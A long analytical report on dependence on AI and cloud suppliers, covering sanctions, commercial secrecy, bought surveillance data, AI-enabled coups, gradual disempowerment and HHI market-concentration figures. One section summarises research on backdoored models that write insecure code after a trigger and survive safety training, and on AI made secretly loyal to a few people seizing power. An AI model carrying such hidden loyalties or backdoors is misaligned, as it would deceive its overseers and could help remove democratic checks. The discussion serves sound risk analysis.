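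Microsoft staff have conceded the limits of local storage. In June 2025 the legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he added that this had not happened. Milward told British MPs that data is equally secure wherever Microsoft holds it, which gives them little reason to keep it in Britain. He also pointed out that the company's British data centres are "not on wheels", but they are of little use to a customer if the software that manages the servers stops accepting the customer's account.

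Customer-held keys are more useful, if the customer really holds them. Some services that providers call "customer-managed" keep the key in the provider's system. Even when the key is kept elsewhere, a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it. For example, Claude could not answer a question on GOV.UK Chat without a readable copy of the question. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory while they process it, which makes spying by the cloud company's staff much harder. The customer must then trust the chip's designer, which is usually American, and researchers have repeatedly found ways round such protection.

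Encryption does not keep a service running, and a customer who holds the only key to an archive still cannot read it if the supplier closes the account. Milward gave MPs two better answers. Microsoft sells Azure Local, a version of its cloud that can run disconnected for a time for certain kinds of work, and it promises to defend government customers in American courts. An assessor should ask how long Azure Local can run before it needs to contact Microsoft, and test it disconnected for that long.

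Microsoft has also offered to store a copy of its source code in a Swiss vault. A Dutch critic quoted by NL Times called this useless to him as a customer. That is a little harsh, because engineers with the code and the right to use it could maintain existing systems during a long dispute, but they could not use it to rebuild a working cloud in the few days that Nayara had.

A locally owned provider has no foreign parent company, but it may still fear foreign sanctions. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud and secure email company, turned down contracts with the ICC, apparently because it feared American sanctions. This fear is reasonable because the United States can also sanction those who assist a sanctioned body, and a small company can hardly survive without banks and American software. However, installed chips normally keep working when their maker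 stops selling new ones, so a locally owned operator may have months or years to adapt to a cut-off that would reach a customer of an American cloud within hours.

The EU's "blocking statute" can forbid European companies from complying with listed American sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option", according to Quell. The EU applied it to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. The statute also cannot force an American company to supply anyone.

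### Whether leverage drives customers away

Milward told MPs that Microsoft would not stay in business for long if it started "willingly cutting off our customers", and that the United States had an interest in protecting one of its greatest exports. The point about staying in business is fair, but Microsoft would not be acting willingly if Washington ordered it to cut customers off. The point about exports holds only if officials put exports ahead of whatever they want from the target. Farrell and Newman also recognised that states might overuse these tools and that their targets would respond.

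Some European public bodies have responded. The ICC replaced Microsoft's software within about 16 months of the first reports about Khan's email. In October 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software, a project it had begun before Trump returned to office. Denmark's digital ministry announced in 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office, and in 2026 France told its ministries to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a government video service by 2027. The European Commission now scores suppliers on sovereignty when it buys cloud services.

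Most of these moves concern email, documents and video calls, for which good substitutes exist. Cloud computing has changed much less. The market analysis company Synergy Research estimated in 2025 that European providers held about 15% of their home market, roughly the same share as in 2022, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 70%. The American companies are adapting to keep their European customers. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, run by staff in the EU, but Amazon still owns it.

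Officials in Washington decide whether to use the leverage, but the companies bear most of any loss of customers. To judge whether that leverage is shrinking, an assessor should count the systems European governments have actually moved, particularly databases and case-handling systems, and give little weight to announcements.

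## Judging whether dependence removes the limits on those in charge

A government and its suppliers can limit each other when each has leverage over the other, but this gives the public little protection when both want the same thing. Whoever controls a fused system might then need less consent from others, including citizens who ask for records, judges who issue warrants, and the soldiers and officials who carry out orders. Commercial secrecy already makes records harder to get, and buying data can let the state avoid seeking a warrant. Replacing soldiers and officials with machines is mostly a forecast, but it could matter more, because every ruler so far has needed people to carry out orders.

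### Commercial secrecy

Someone who loses a benefit can ask a public agency why, a journalist can request the agency's records, and an auditor can ask how it spent its money. If a company runs the agency's system, the agency may not have the information, or may have promised to keep it confidential.

The US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold confidential commercial information. Many courts used to make agencies release such information unless disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, in a case about a request by a South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, for the amount of food stamp money each shop received. Agencies can now generally withhold information if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, though some courts also require foreseeable harm. Agencies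 usually consult the company before releasing its information, so a supplier has some say in what the public learns about the government.

Secrecy can also keep an agency from understanding its own decisions. Houston's school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS, which treated its formulas as trade secrets, so neither the district nor the teachers who could lose their jobs had a way to check the scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

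Companies need some secrecy, since few would invest in software that a rival could copy from a public file. But outsiders can learn a lot about a system without seeing its formulas, as DSIT's record of GOV.UK Chat shows. An assessor can request one figure, such as the share of automated decisions that officials later reversed, and note who refuses and why. If the supplier never gave the agency the figure, that is worse than a refusal, because nobody in government could have checked it either.

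### Surveillance that agencies can buy

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before a search. To get one, they must give a judge their reasons, and their application leaves a record that a defendant can later challenge. If police buy the information instead, they need only a budget and a willing seller.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police needed a warrant to get 127 days of a phone's location history from a mobile network. Data brokers sell similar information, much of it from phone apps and online advertising. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not think the ruling covered data it bought. In March 2026 the FBI told the Senate that it was still buying location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data*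 (2026).

In June 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, declassified a report by its own advisers. The agencies were collecting a "significant amount" of commercial data, according to a passage quoted in *ODNI Report Reveals ‘Significant’ Privacy Concerns for U.S. Citizens* (Pompilio, 2023). *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023) points out that the agencies did not know how much they collected, what types of data they had or what they did with it. Baumohl wrote for EPIC, which campaigns for privacy, but the finding comes from the government's own report. Three months later the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies had broken privacy rules when they bought and used phone location data. One employee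 had reportedly used the data to track colleagues.

Analysis makes such data much more powerful. ODNI (2024) accepted that data which seems harmless on its own can raise significant privacy and civil liberties concerns when agencies apply sophisticated tools to it in bulk. The movements of a million phones were of limited use when analysts had to study them one at a time, but software can identify everyone who attended a protest and find where they slept that night.

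The law on buying location data may be changing. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that even short-term surveillance of a person's movements through location data is a search under the Fourth Amendment (Crocker and Lynch, 2026, *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data*). The case concerned a geofence warrant, which makes a company identify the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Because a warrant compelled Google to hand over the data, the ruling does not necessarily cover an agency that buys data from a willing seller. Justice Elena Kagan compared location data to emails, photographs and documents (ABC News, 2026, *Supreme Court limits use of 'geofence warrants' amid cellphone data privacy concerns*). If that comparison holds, agencies will find it harder to argue that people give up their privacy when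 an app records where they are. The FBI made its statement to the Senate three months before the ruling, so an assessor should check whether the FBI has since changed its practice.

Outsiders still know more about the commercial data that intelligence agencies buy than about what federal law enforcement buys. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on commercial data in September 2026, including how much the intelligence agencies spend and how much sensitive data they buy. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require similar disclosure from federal law enforcement.

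Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) buys analysis as well as data. In 2025 it gave Palantir a contract worth about $30m for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree* (Quintin, 2026), published by EFF, calls the surveillance industry "an irresistible tool for anti-democratic forces". That is a campaigner's judgement about what governments might do, and the purchases alone do not establish it. ICE also still needed people. The Department of Homeland Security announced in January 2026 that ICE had hired 12,000 officers and agents in under a year, more than doubling their number. In this case, technology made a larger workforce more effective, and Congress still had to fund that workforce.

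### Replacing people who might refuse

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some officers delayed or disobeyed orders to remove legislators, who within hours voted to lift martial law. If the troops had been machines that followed every order, the legislators would have had less time to vote.

A simple calculation illustrates why the number of people matters. Suppose an unlawful order needs 500 people to carry it out, and each has a 1% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is:

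0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

If automation cuts the number to ten, it becomes:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

People watch what their colleagues do, so they tend to refuse together or not at all, and one refusal rarely stops an order. But automation reduces the number of people who could start a wider refusal.

Governments have already automated some decisions that officials used to make. From 2013 to 2015 Michigan used a system called MiDAS, built by private contractors, to detect fraud in unemployment claims. For much of that time it could accuse claimants and impose penalties without a person reviewing the case. When the state examined some 22,000 of these automated findings, it reversed 93% of them. An official who had to sign each accusation might have noticed that most were wrong. MiDAS was much less capable than current AI, so a government does not need advanced technology to remove the check that officials provide.

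### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Their argument has four main premises:

1. People who seize power have always needed many others to help them or stand aside.
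2. AI systems will become able to do the work of those others, including soldiers and officials.
3. A few people at the top of a government or an AI company could make these systems loyal to themselves, openly or secretly, or keep the most capable ones for their own use.
4. Without new safeguards, existing laws and checks would not stop them in time.

History supports the first premise. Small units have carried out many successful coups, but only because most of the army chose not to fight them.

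Current technology supports part of the claim that machines can replace the people a government depends on. AI agents can write software and complete long office tasks with little supervision, and they have begun to replace some clerks and analysts. Armies use armed drones in large numbers, but the replacement of soldiers remains a forecast, because people still supply and repair the drones and no government could hold a city with machines alone.

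The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Developers can shape what a model will say, as DeepSeek's censorship shows. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code until a certain cue appeared and insecure code afterwards, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. That behaviour is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person, and there is no public evidence that any deployed system is secretly loyal in this way. Unequal access is better documented, since the voluntary framework gives the US government a head start of up to 30 days on new models. The head start is useful, but nobody has shown that it could give anyone control of a country.

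The fourth premise is the hardest to test because it depends on safeguards that governments and companies could still adopt. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies check models for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable systems among several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Sceptics can reply that rulers would still need a great many people, because AI depends on power stations, repair crews and chip factories, many of them abroad. This is a good reason to doubt that any current government could manage without broad cooperation. Future rulers, however, might need only a few thousand well-paid engineers, who are easier to reward or watch than a whole army. Foreign chipmakers that cut off supplies would also constrain rulers only slowly, since installed chips would keep working.

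Companies and officials also have rival aims, which makes a joint seizure of power less likely. Musk and Trump threatened each other's interests in public, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. But a company's refusal restrains a government only if the government cannot easily switch to another supplier. Buying from several suppliers protects a government from one company's hidden control, but it also lets officials ignore any single company that refuses to take part in an abuse. Rivalry between companies and officials also does not restrain a leader who controls both.

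### The argument about gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people's work and cooperation. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, on soldiers who can question orders, and on officials who apply the law with some discretion. If AI provided revenue, security and administration, governments would have less reason to listen to the public, even if elections continued.

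| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people, but not automatically | Strong; governments have revoked rights and seized property within a few years |
| People influence them through votes and purchases, and because they need human work | Strong for votes and purchases; disputed for how much the need for work adds |
| If AI replaces that work, people lose both kinds of influence | Mostly a forecast; labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century |
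| AI will pursue harmful incentives more effectively than people do | Partial; recommendation algorithms already promote addictive content |
| Problems in one system make the others worse | Good for money and politics, as companies spend profits on lobbying |
| People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes | A forecast that depends on all the others |

Kulveit and colleagues' main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as their oil income grew, while Michael Ross found that oil had made authoritarian governments more durable since about 1980. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison therefore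 supports a warning about countries with weak institutions more than a prediction for all countries.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the theory leaves out negative feedback, meaning reactions that slow a process down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, sometimes before the change they fear has arrived. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of depicting a society that moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This goes slightly too far, because they do discuss resistance. They expect it to fail because companies that profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

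Neither side has settled whether resistance would be strong enough. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict, but he also lists lock-in, which can make a bad arrangement last, among the processes that will shape the outcome. Michigan's experience supports both sides. The state stopped the automated accusations after about two years, so institutions did adapt, but claimants waited until 2022 for a $20m settlement. The state could correct its mistake because it still had staff to review the files and courts to hear the claims. An institution that has given up those resources will find it much harder to adapt.

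### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5).

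The table lists the four risks with the highest average severity. The last two columns give the average chance of catastrophic harm if governments and companies carry on as they are, and if they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Catastrophic harm, current practice | Catastrophic harm, practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
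| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The experts thought practical efforts would help less with power centralisation than with the other three risks. One wrote that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes centralisation hard to reverse by technical means. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

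The 18% figure covers more than the chance of a dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and catastrophic harm could mean over a million deaths, over $100bn in financial losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts had different outcomes in mind, with one pointing to the ten largest companies' 38% share of the S&P 500 index of American shares and another to large companies driving AI start-ups out of business. Neither outcome would by itself leave most people powerless, as Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration requires.

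The 18% average has a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8%, but individual answers varied more widely. Saeri and colleagues report sharp disagreement about the chance of catastrophe, and list power centralisation among the risks that are hard to estimate because there are no comparable historical cases. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. People who specialise in a danger may overestimate it, since in forecasting research specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate predictions do. Although the study is good evidence that many specialists take power centralisation seriously, it only weakly supports any estimate of how likely entrenchment is.

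### Signs of entrenchment

Handing work to AI does not by itself make a loss of control permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Dependence becomes entrenchment when these no longer offer a realistic way to reverse it.

| Question | Ordinary dependence | Sign of entrenchment |
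|---|---|---|
| Who can examine the system? | Auditors can, even if the public cannot | The agency has no records, and the supplier refuses to provide any |
| What limits surveillance? | Someone outside the agency approves or reviews it | The agency buys data that it would otherwise need a warrant to get, and publishes no figures |
| Who can refuse an order? | Staff at several levels can halt the system | Only the leadership or the supplier can halt it |
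| Who could take over the work? | Another supplier or public staff, at some cost | Nobody, and the agency has stopped training people who could |
| Do the government and its suppliers still restrain each other? | Each sometimes refuses the other's demands | Companies that refuse lose their contracts, and the rest comply |
| Could a new government undo the arrangement? | Yes, when contracts end or the law changes | The people who would lose by the change can block it |

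A single sign may only indicate bad management, since an agency with poor records could still replace its supplier. Several together are more serious, especially if they grow worse after a change of government or a public scandal. An assessor should also look for cases in which someone used these powers, such as an auditor who obtained a confidential file or an official who stopped an automated decision. If nobody has tried to use them for years, they may not work in practice.

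## Calculating concentration along the AI supply chain

Whether another supplier could take over a public function depends partly on how many suppliers there are and how large each one is. Economists usually summarise both with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one firm's percentage share of the market. A market with a single firm scores 100² = 10,000, while a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

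Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. A market that scores 2,500, for example, is as concentrated as one with four equal firms.

### One market by hand

High-bandwidth memory is easy to calculate because only three firms make it. SK Hynix has about 57% of the market. Akimitsu does not print the shares of Samsung and Micron, but the published score implies that one has about 22% and the other 21%:

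57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

10,000 ÷ 4,174 ≈ 2.4 equal firms

SK Hynix accounts for more than three quarters of the score. An assessor who can find only the largest firms' shares can therefore often estimate the score closely.

American regulators use the index to screen mergers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the market above that level and raises the HHI by more than 100 points, though the companies can rebut this with evidence. The increase is twice the product of the two firms' shares, so a merger of Samsung's and Micron's memory businesses would add:

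2 × 22 × 21 = 924 points

The 1,800 threshold lies between the scores for five equal firms (2,000) and six (1,667). The choice of threshold is a matter of judgement. US officials adopted 1,800 in 1982, raised the threshold to 2,500 in 2010 and restored 1,800 in 2023. The Trump administration has kept the 2023 guidelines, according to MLex's *US FTC Chairman Ferguson announces 2023 federal merger guidelines will remain*. A market that scored 2,000 throughout would have become "highly concentrated" in 2023 without any change in its firms. A score above 1,800 is not illegal unless a merger is involved.

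### The scores for each layer

Akimitsu calculated the HHI for much of the AI supply chain as of July 2026 and defined four grades of confidence. A "measured" figure comes from an official statistic or a direct count, and a "derived" figure is calculated from measured figures. A "modelled" figure is a documented estimate, and a "proxy" stands in for something hard to observe.

The model figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. The cloud, memory and packaging figures come from the market research companies Synergy Research, Counterpoint Research and TrendForce. The gallium figures come from the US Geological Survey (USGS).

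| Layer | HHI | Equal participants | Data source | Confidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 1,149 | 8.7 firms | OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | Proxy |
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7.1 firms | Synergy Research, 2025 | Proxy, because it uses revenue in place of installed computing capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 firms | Counterpoint Research, 2025 | None printed |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 firms | TrendForce, 2025 | None printed |
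| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 firm | Published research that names ASML as the only maker | None printed |
| Gallium production | 9,804 | 1.02 countries | USGS, 2025 estimate | Measured country shares, derived index |

The missing grades matter little for lithography, because its score follows from there being only one maker. The memory and packaging scores rest on analysts' estimates, which change from quarter to quarter, but TSMC's share of packaging would have to fall from 90% to about 42% before its contribution to the score dropped below 1,800. Akimitsu also leaves out the squared market shares of firms too small for the source to list separately, so the scores are minimums. For packaging, this could lower the score by at most 100 points, because TSMC's competitors together hold only 10% of the market.

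The figure for model usage is much less reliable because it covers only traffic through OpenRouter, which appeals to developers who want to switch easily between models. It excludes people who use ChatGPT in a browser, as well as GOV.UK Chat, which reaches Claude through Amazon. Chinese developers had about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026. That share is unlikely to hold for all AI use, since OpenAI alone has around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The true score could therefore be well above 1,149. Akimitsu also cites a score of about 490 based on the number of frontier models each developer released in 2025, but that method gives a model nobody uses the same weight as one with millions of users.

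Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steadily from models towards raw materials, and that public debate focuses on the wrong end of the chain. The chip figures strongly support the claim that the physical layers are more concentrated than the cloud, but the rise is not steady. One firm supplies about 86% of AI processors, so that market scores at least 86² = 7,396. Memory, an input to those processors, scores much lower. Copper mining scores only 1,206, below the cloud. The largest jump is between cloud services and the chips that run them.

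Part of the apparent rise also comes from a change of unit. Akimitsu measures the layers from models to lithography by firm, but minerals by country, so the gallium score treats all Chinese producers as one. Treating the developers on OpenRouter the same way, with about 66% for China and 33% for the United States, gives:

66² + 33² = 5,445

Models would then look more concentrated than memory. Counting by country makes sense when a government can control what its companies export, and by firm when the companies decide for themselves. An assessor should not compare a firm score with a country score as if they measured the same thing.

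### Why the physical layers are more concentrated

A new AI developer can rent computing power and build on an existing open-weight model. A competitor to ASML would have to reproduce decades of engineering to sell a few very expensive machines to a handful of customers. Nikon and Canon, which make older types of lithography machine, both gave up on the most advanced kind.

The location of ore explains little of the concentration in mineral supply. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. Akimitsu's concentration score for graphite is 1,833 for reserves, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. Gallium doesn't need its own mine, because refiners can extract it while turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium.

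Cost explains the concentration of gallium production more than geology does. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal became available. Anyone who builds a new refinery now faces an experienced competitor that can cut its prices until the newcomer fails, so private investors have little reason to go first.

Akimitsu argues that antitrust law cannot reach these layers because they are in foreign or state hands. The conclusion is right, but location is only part of the reason. American and European regulators can act against foreign companies that harm customers in their markets. But ASML became the only supplier by succeeding where others failed, which is legal, and no court can create a second supplier. The Chinese state is the obstacle with gallium. American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices, and in 2021 an appeals court dismissed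 the case because Chinese law had required the companies to fix them. Governments that want to weaken such chokepoints therefore rely on subsidies, stockpiles, guaranteed purchases and export controls of their own.

A high score for a mineral also points to a different danger from a high score for cloud services. The effect of a price rise on the cost of a finished product depends on the input's share of that cost. Suppose gallium makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip and its price doubles:

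0.1% × 100% = 0.1% increase in the cost of the chip

A chipmaker would hardly notice a rise in the price of gallium, but it could not make a chip that needs gallium if the supply stopped. Whoever controls such an input therefore gains leverage mainly by withholding it. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, then suspended the ban in November 2025.

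The HHI also doesn't measure how long such leverage would last. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times the gallium the world now produces. Recovering it would require new equipment at existing plants, so a gallium ban would probably become much less effective over several years. A ban on ASML's machines would remain effective for much longer.

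### How the market boundary changes the verdict

Before calculating any score, an assessor has to decide which suppliers belong in the market. Worldwide, the cloud scores 1,410, which is below the American threshold. The verdict changes in the market that the CMA examined for its UK cloud investigation, where Microsoft and AWS each held 30–40% of basic computing and storage. The two companies' contribution is therefore at least:

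30² + 30² = 1,800

At the top of the range, the sum would be 40² + 40² = 3,200. Every other supplier's squared share adds to this, so the market is highly concentrated by the American standard even at the bottom of the range.

The worldwide figure is lower partly because it includes companies such as Alibaba, which has a large business in China but would be unlikely to be trusted with a British ministry's files. Counting suppliers that a customer would never use makes the customer's choice look wider than it is.

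Competition regulators often test a market's boundary by asking whether a single company that owned every product inside it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to products outside the boundary, regulators widen it. For a public body worried about losing a service, an assessor could instead ask which suppliers the body could move to before the interruption did serious harm. If security rules leave a ministry with two approved suppliers of equal size, its market scores 5,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, however many cloud companies operate worldwide.

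The choice of market boundaries can even reverse a trend in concentration. A study that Akimitsu cites found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. This can happen when a national chain opens a shop in a town that previously had only one, which makes the chain larger nationally but gives people in the town more choice.

### Shared investors and suppliers that compete with their customers

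The formula assumes that each firm makes its own decisions. Suppose two cloud companies each have 20% of the market. They add 20² + 20² = 800 points, but if one investor controlled both, they would act as a single firm and should add 40² = 1,600. A minority shareholding falls between the two, depending on how much influence the investor has.

Large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard each hold shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Economists disagree about whether such holdings weaken competition. A 2018 study of American airlines by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu linked shared investors to fares that were 3–7% higher, but later studies using other methods found little or no effect. Shared investors are therefore not yet enough reason to count the three cloud companies as one when calculating concentration.

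Epoch AI says in its notes on chip ownership that some of the computing power it attributes to technology companies may belong partly to data centre developers or outside investors, as with some of xAI's sites. Other companies own their data centres outright but have used them as security for loans. An assessor would need the financing documents as well as the market shares to find out who could take control after a default.

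Companies in this industry also supply their competitors. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, develops its own models and rents computing power to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which both sell their own models. A calculation for the model market would count Google and Anthropic as independent competitors, although Google could hold Anthropic back by charging it more or giving it less capacity. Google would lose rental income if it did, so the relationship does not prove that Google would do this. An assessor should note such links beside the score and look for cases where a supplier gave a competitor worse terms than it gave other customers.

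### Who owns the computing power

The HHI would be the same whether companies or ministries owned the machines, but the difference matters to a government that wants to run its own systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's data, sorted known AI supercomputers by owner. Companies' share of total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Systems with mixed ownership or substantial public funding made up the rest.

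The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, so one large addition could change the percentages noticeably. But governments usually publish more about their machines than companies do, which means the true shift was probably larger. In early 2025 El Capitan, the largest known public system, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. The leading company systems had grown 2.7-fold a year since 2019, and the leading public ones 1.9-fold:

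2.7 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.4

At those rates, the ratio between them would double about every two years.

Epoch AI's newer figures, published in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), count chips rather than whole supercomputers and cover the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power. They run to the end of 2025, when the five largest American hyperscalers owned 71% of the total. Google alone had about 25%, equivalent to roughly five million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad.

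That leaves about 24% for all other owners, including xAI, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, businesses that buy their own chips, and public laboratories. Epoch AI does not give a separate figure for governments, but outside China their share must be well below 24%. Around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects supported by governments outside the United States. Epoch AI found that companies appear to own most of these projects too, so an announcement of a "sovereign" data centre is poor evidence that a state controls it.

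These shares allow a rough HHI estimate. Google's 25% contributes 625 points. The other four hyperscalers hold 46% between them, which adds about 530 points if they are equal in size and about 1,070 if they are as unequal as possible with none larger than Google. The total is between roughly 1,150 and 1,700, and the remaining owners are too small to add much. The concentration of ownership of the world's AI computing power, measured by firm, is probably below the American threshold.

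By country the result is very different, because all five companies are American:

71² = 5,041

An American agency choosing a supplier should use the firm-level figure, because the five companies compete for its business. A foreign ministry that fears an order from Washington should use the country-level figure, because one government has authority over all five.

Ownership differs from use as well, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they need. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025:

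| Developer | Computing power used, in H100 equivalents | Share of the five developers' total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10% |

If these five were the whole market, its HHI would be about 2,220. But they used only around 30% of the world's AI computing power, so measured as shares of the world total, their usage adds about 210 points to the global HHI. The higher score is more relevant to who can develop frontier models. The estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere between 1 million and 2.5 million. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share of the world total to grow, possibly by a lot within a few years.

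Governments can rent computing power, and they can control machines that others own. The US government did not need to own the computers that ran Anthropic's Fable model to force the company to take it offline in June 2026. Ownership figures therefore understate the power of a government with legal authority over the owners. They are a better guide to what other governments could run if those owners stopped serving them.

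### From concentration to market power and political power

American courts have linked concentration to harm since the Supreme Court's Philadelphia National Bank decision of 1963. *Merger Law* (Hovenkamp, 2026) traces the decision to economists who associated concentrated markets with follow-the-leader pricing, stagnation and higher profit margins. Many economists have since become more cautious about inferring harm from concentration.

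Akimitsu summarises two warnings from 2019. Carl Shapiro argued that concentration alone does not reliably measure market power, the ability to keep prices above the level that competition would allow. A national concentration figure may not match any market in which customers choose, and concentration can rise because an efficient firm wins customers from weaker ones. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton warned against inferring market power directly from concentration and called for detailed study of each industry.

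If a cloud company improves its software, cuts its prices and grows from 30% of the market to 50%, its contribution to the HHI rises from 900 to 2,500 even though its customers pay less. Conversely, the benefits agency in the earlier example had a rival supplier ready to do the work for £2m a year less, but its existing supplier could still raise the price because switching cost too much. An assessor would have learned more from the agency's switching costs than from the market's HHI.

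Akimitsu replies that these warnings apply less to chokepoints, because the study defines each one as a single production step that buyers cannot avoid. This argument is convincing for lithography, where chipmakers have no substitute, but less so for memory, where a few very large customers can bargain hard and encourage the smaller suppliers to expand.

Market power is also different from political power. ASML's market has the highest possible HHI and its machines are very profitable, but it has never been able to sell its most advanced ones in China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, would not license the exports. Its monopoly made it a more useful target for governments, since controlling one company was enough to control the whole supply. The thousands of car dealers in the United States each have a small share of the national market, yet they have persuaded most states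 to restrict carmakers' direct sales to the public. Their influence comes from organisation and from having members in nearly every legislator's district, which market shares don't measure.

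## Measuring a public body's dependence and the balance of power

Market shares also don't show whether a particular ministry could leave the company that runs its payroll. Measuring that dependence requires figures about the ministry itself, which public bodies rarely publish.

### Six measures of dependence

| Measure | Data needed | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of critical functions on one supplier | A list of critical functions, with the supplier of each layer beneath them | Counting contracts, which misses a cloud provider underneath another company's software |
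| Share of spending | Payments to each supplier, with resellers' invoices split by product | Treating everything a reseller earns as money for the cloud company |
| Contracts awarded without competition | Award notices, number of bids, later extensions | Assuming that a purchase from an approved list was competitive |
| Exit time against notice period | A timed trial move, the termination clause, the time needed to buy a replacement | Starting the clock only when the new supplier signs |
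| In-house capacity | Number of public employees who can run, repair and change each system | Counting the whole IT department, including contractors and contract managers |
| Audit rights | The audit clause, subcontractors' terms, reports of past audits | Counting a right that nobody has the skill or access to use |

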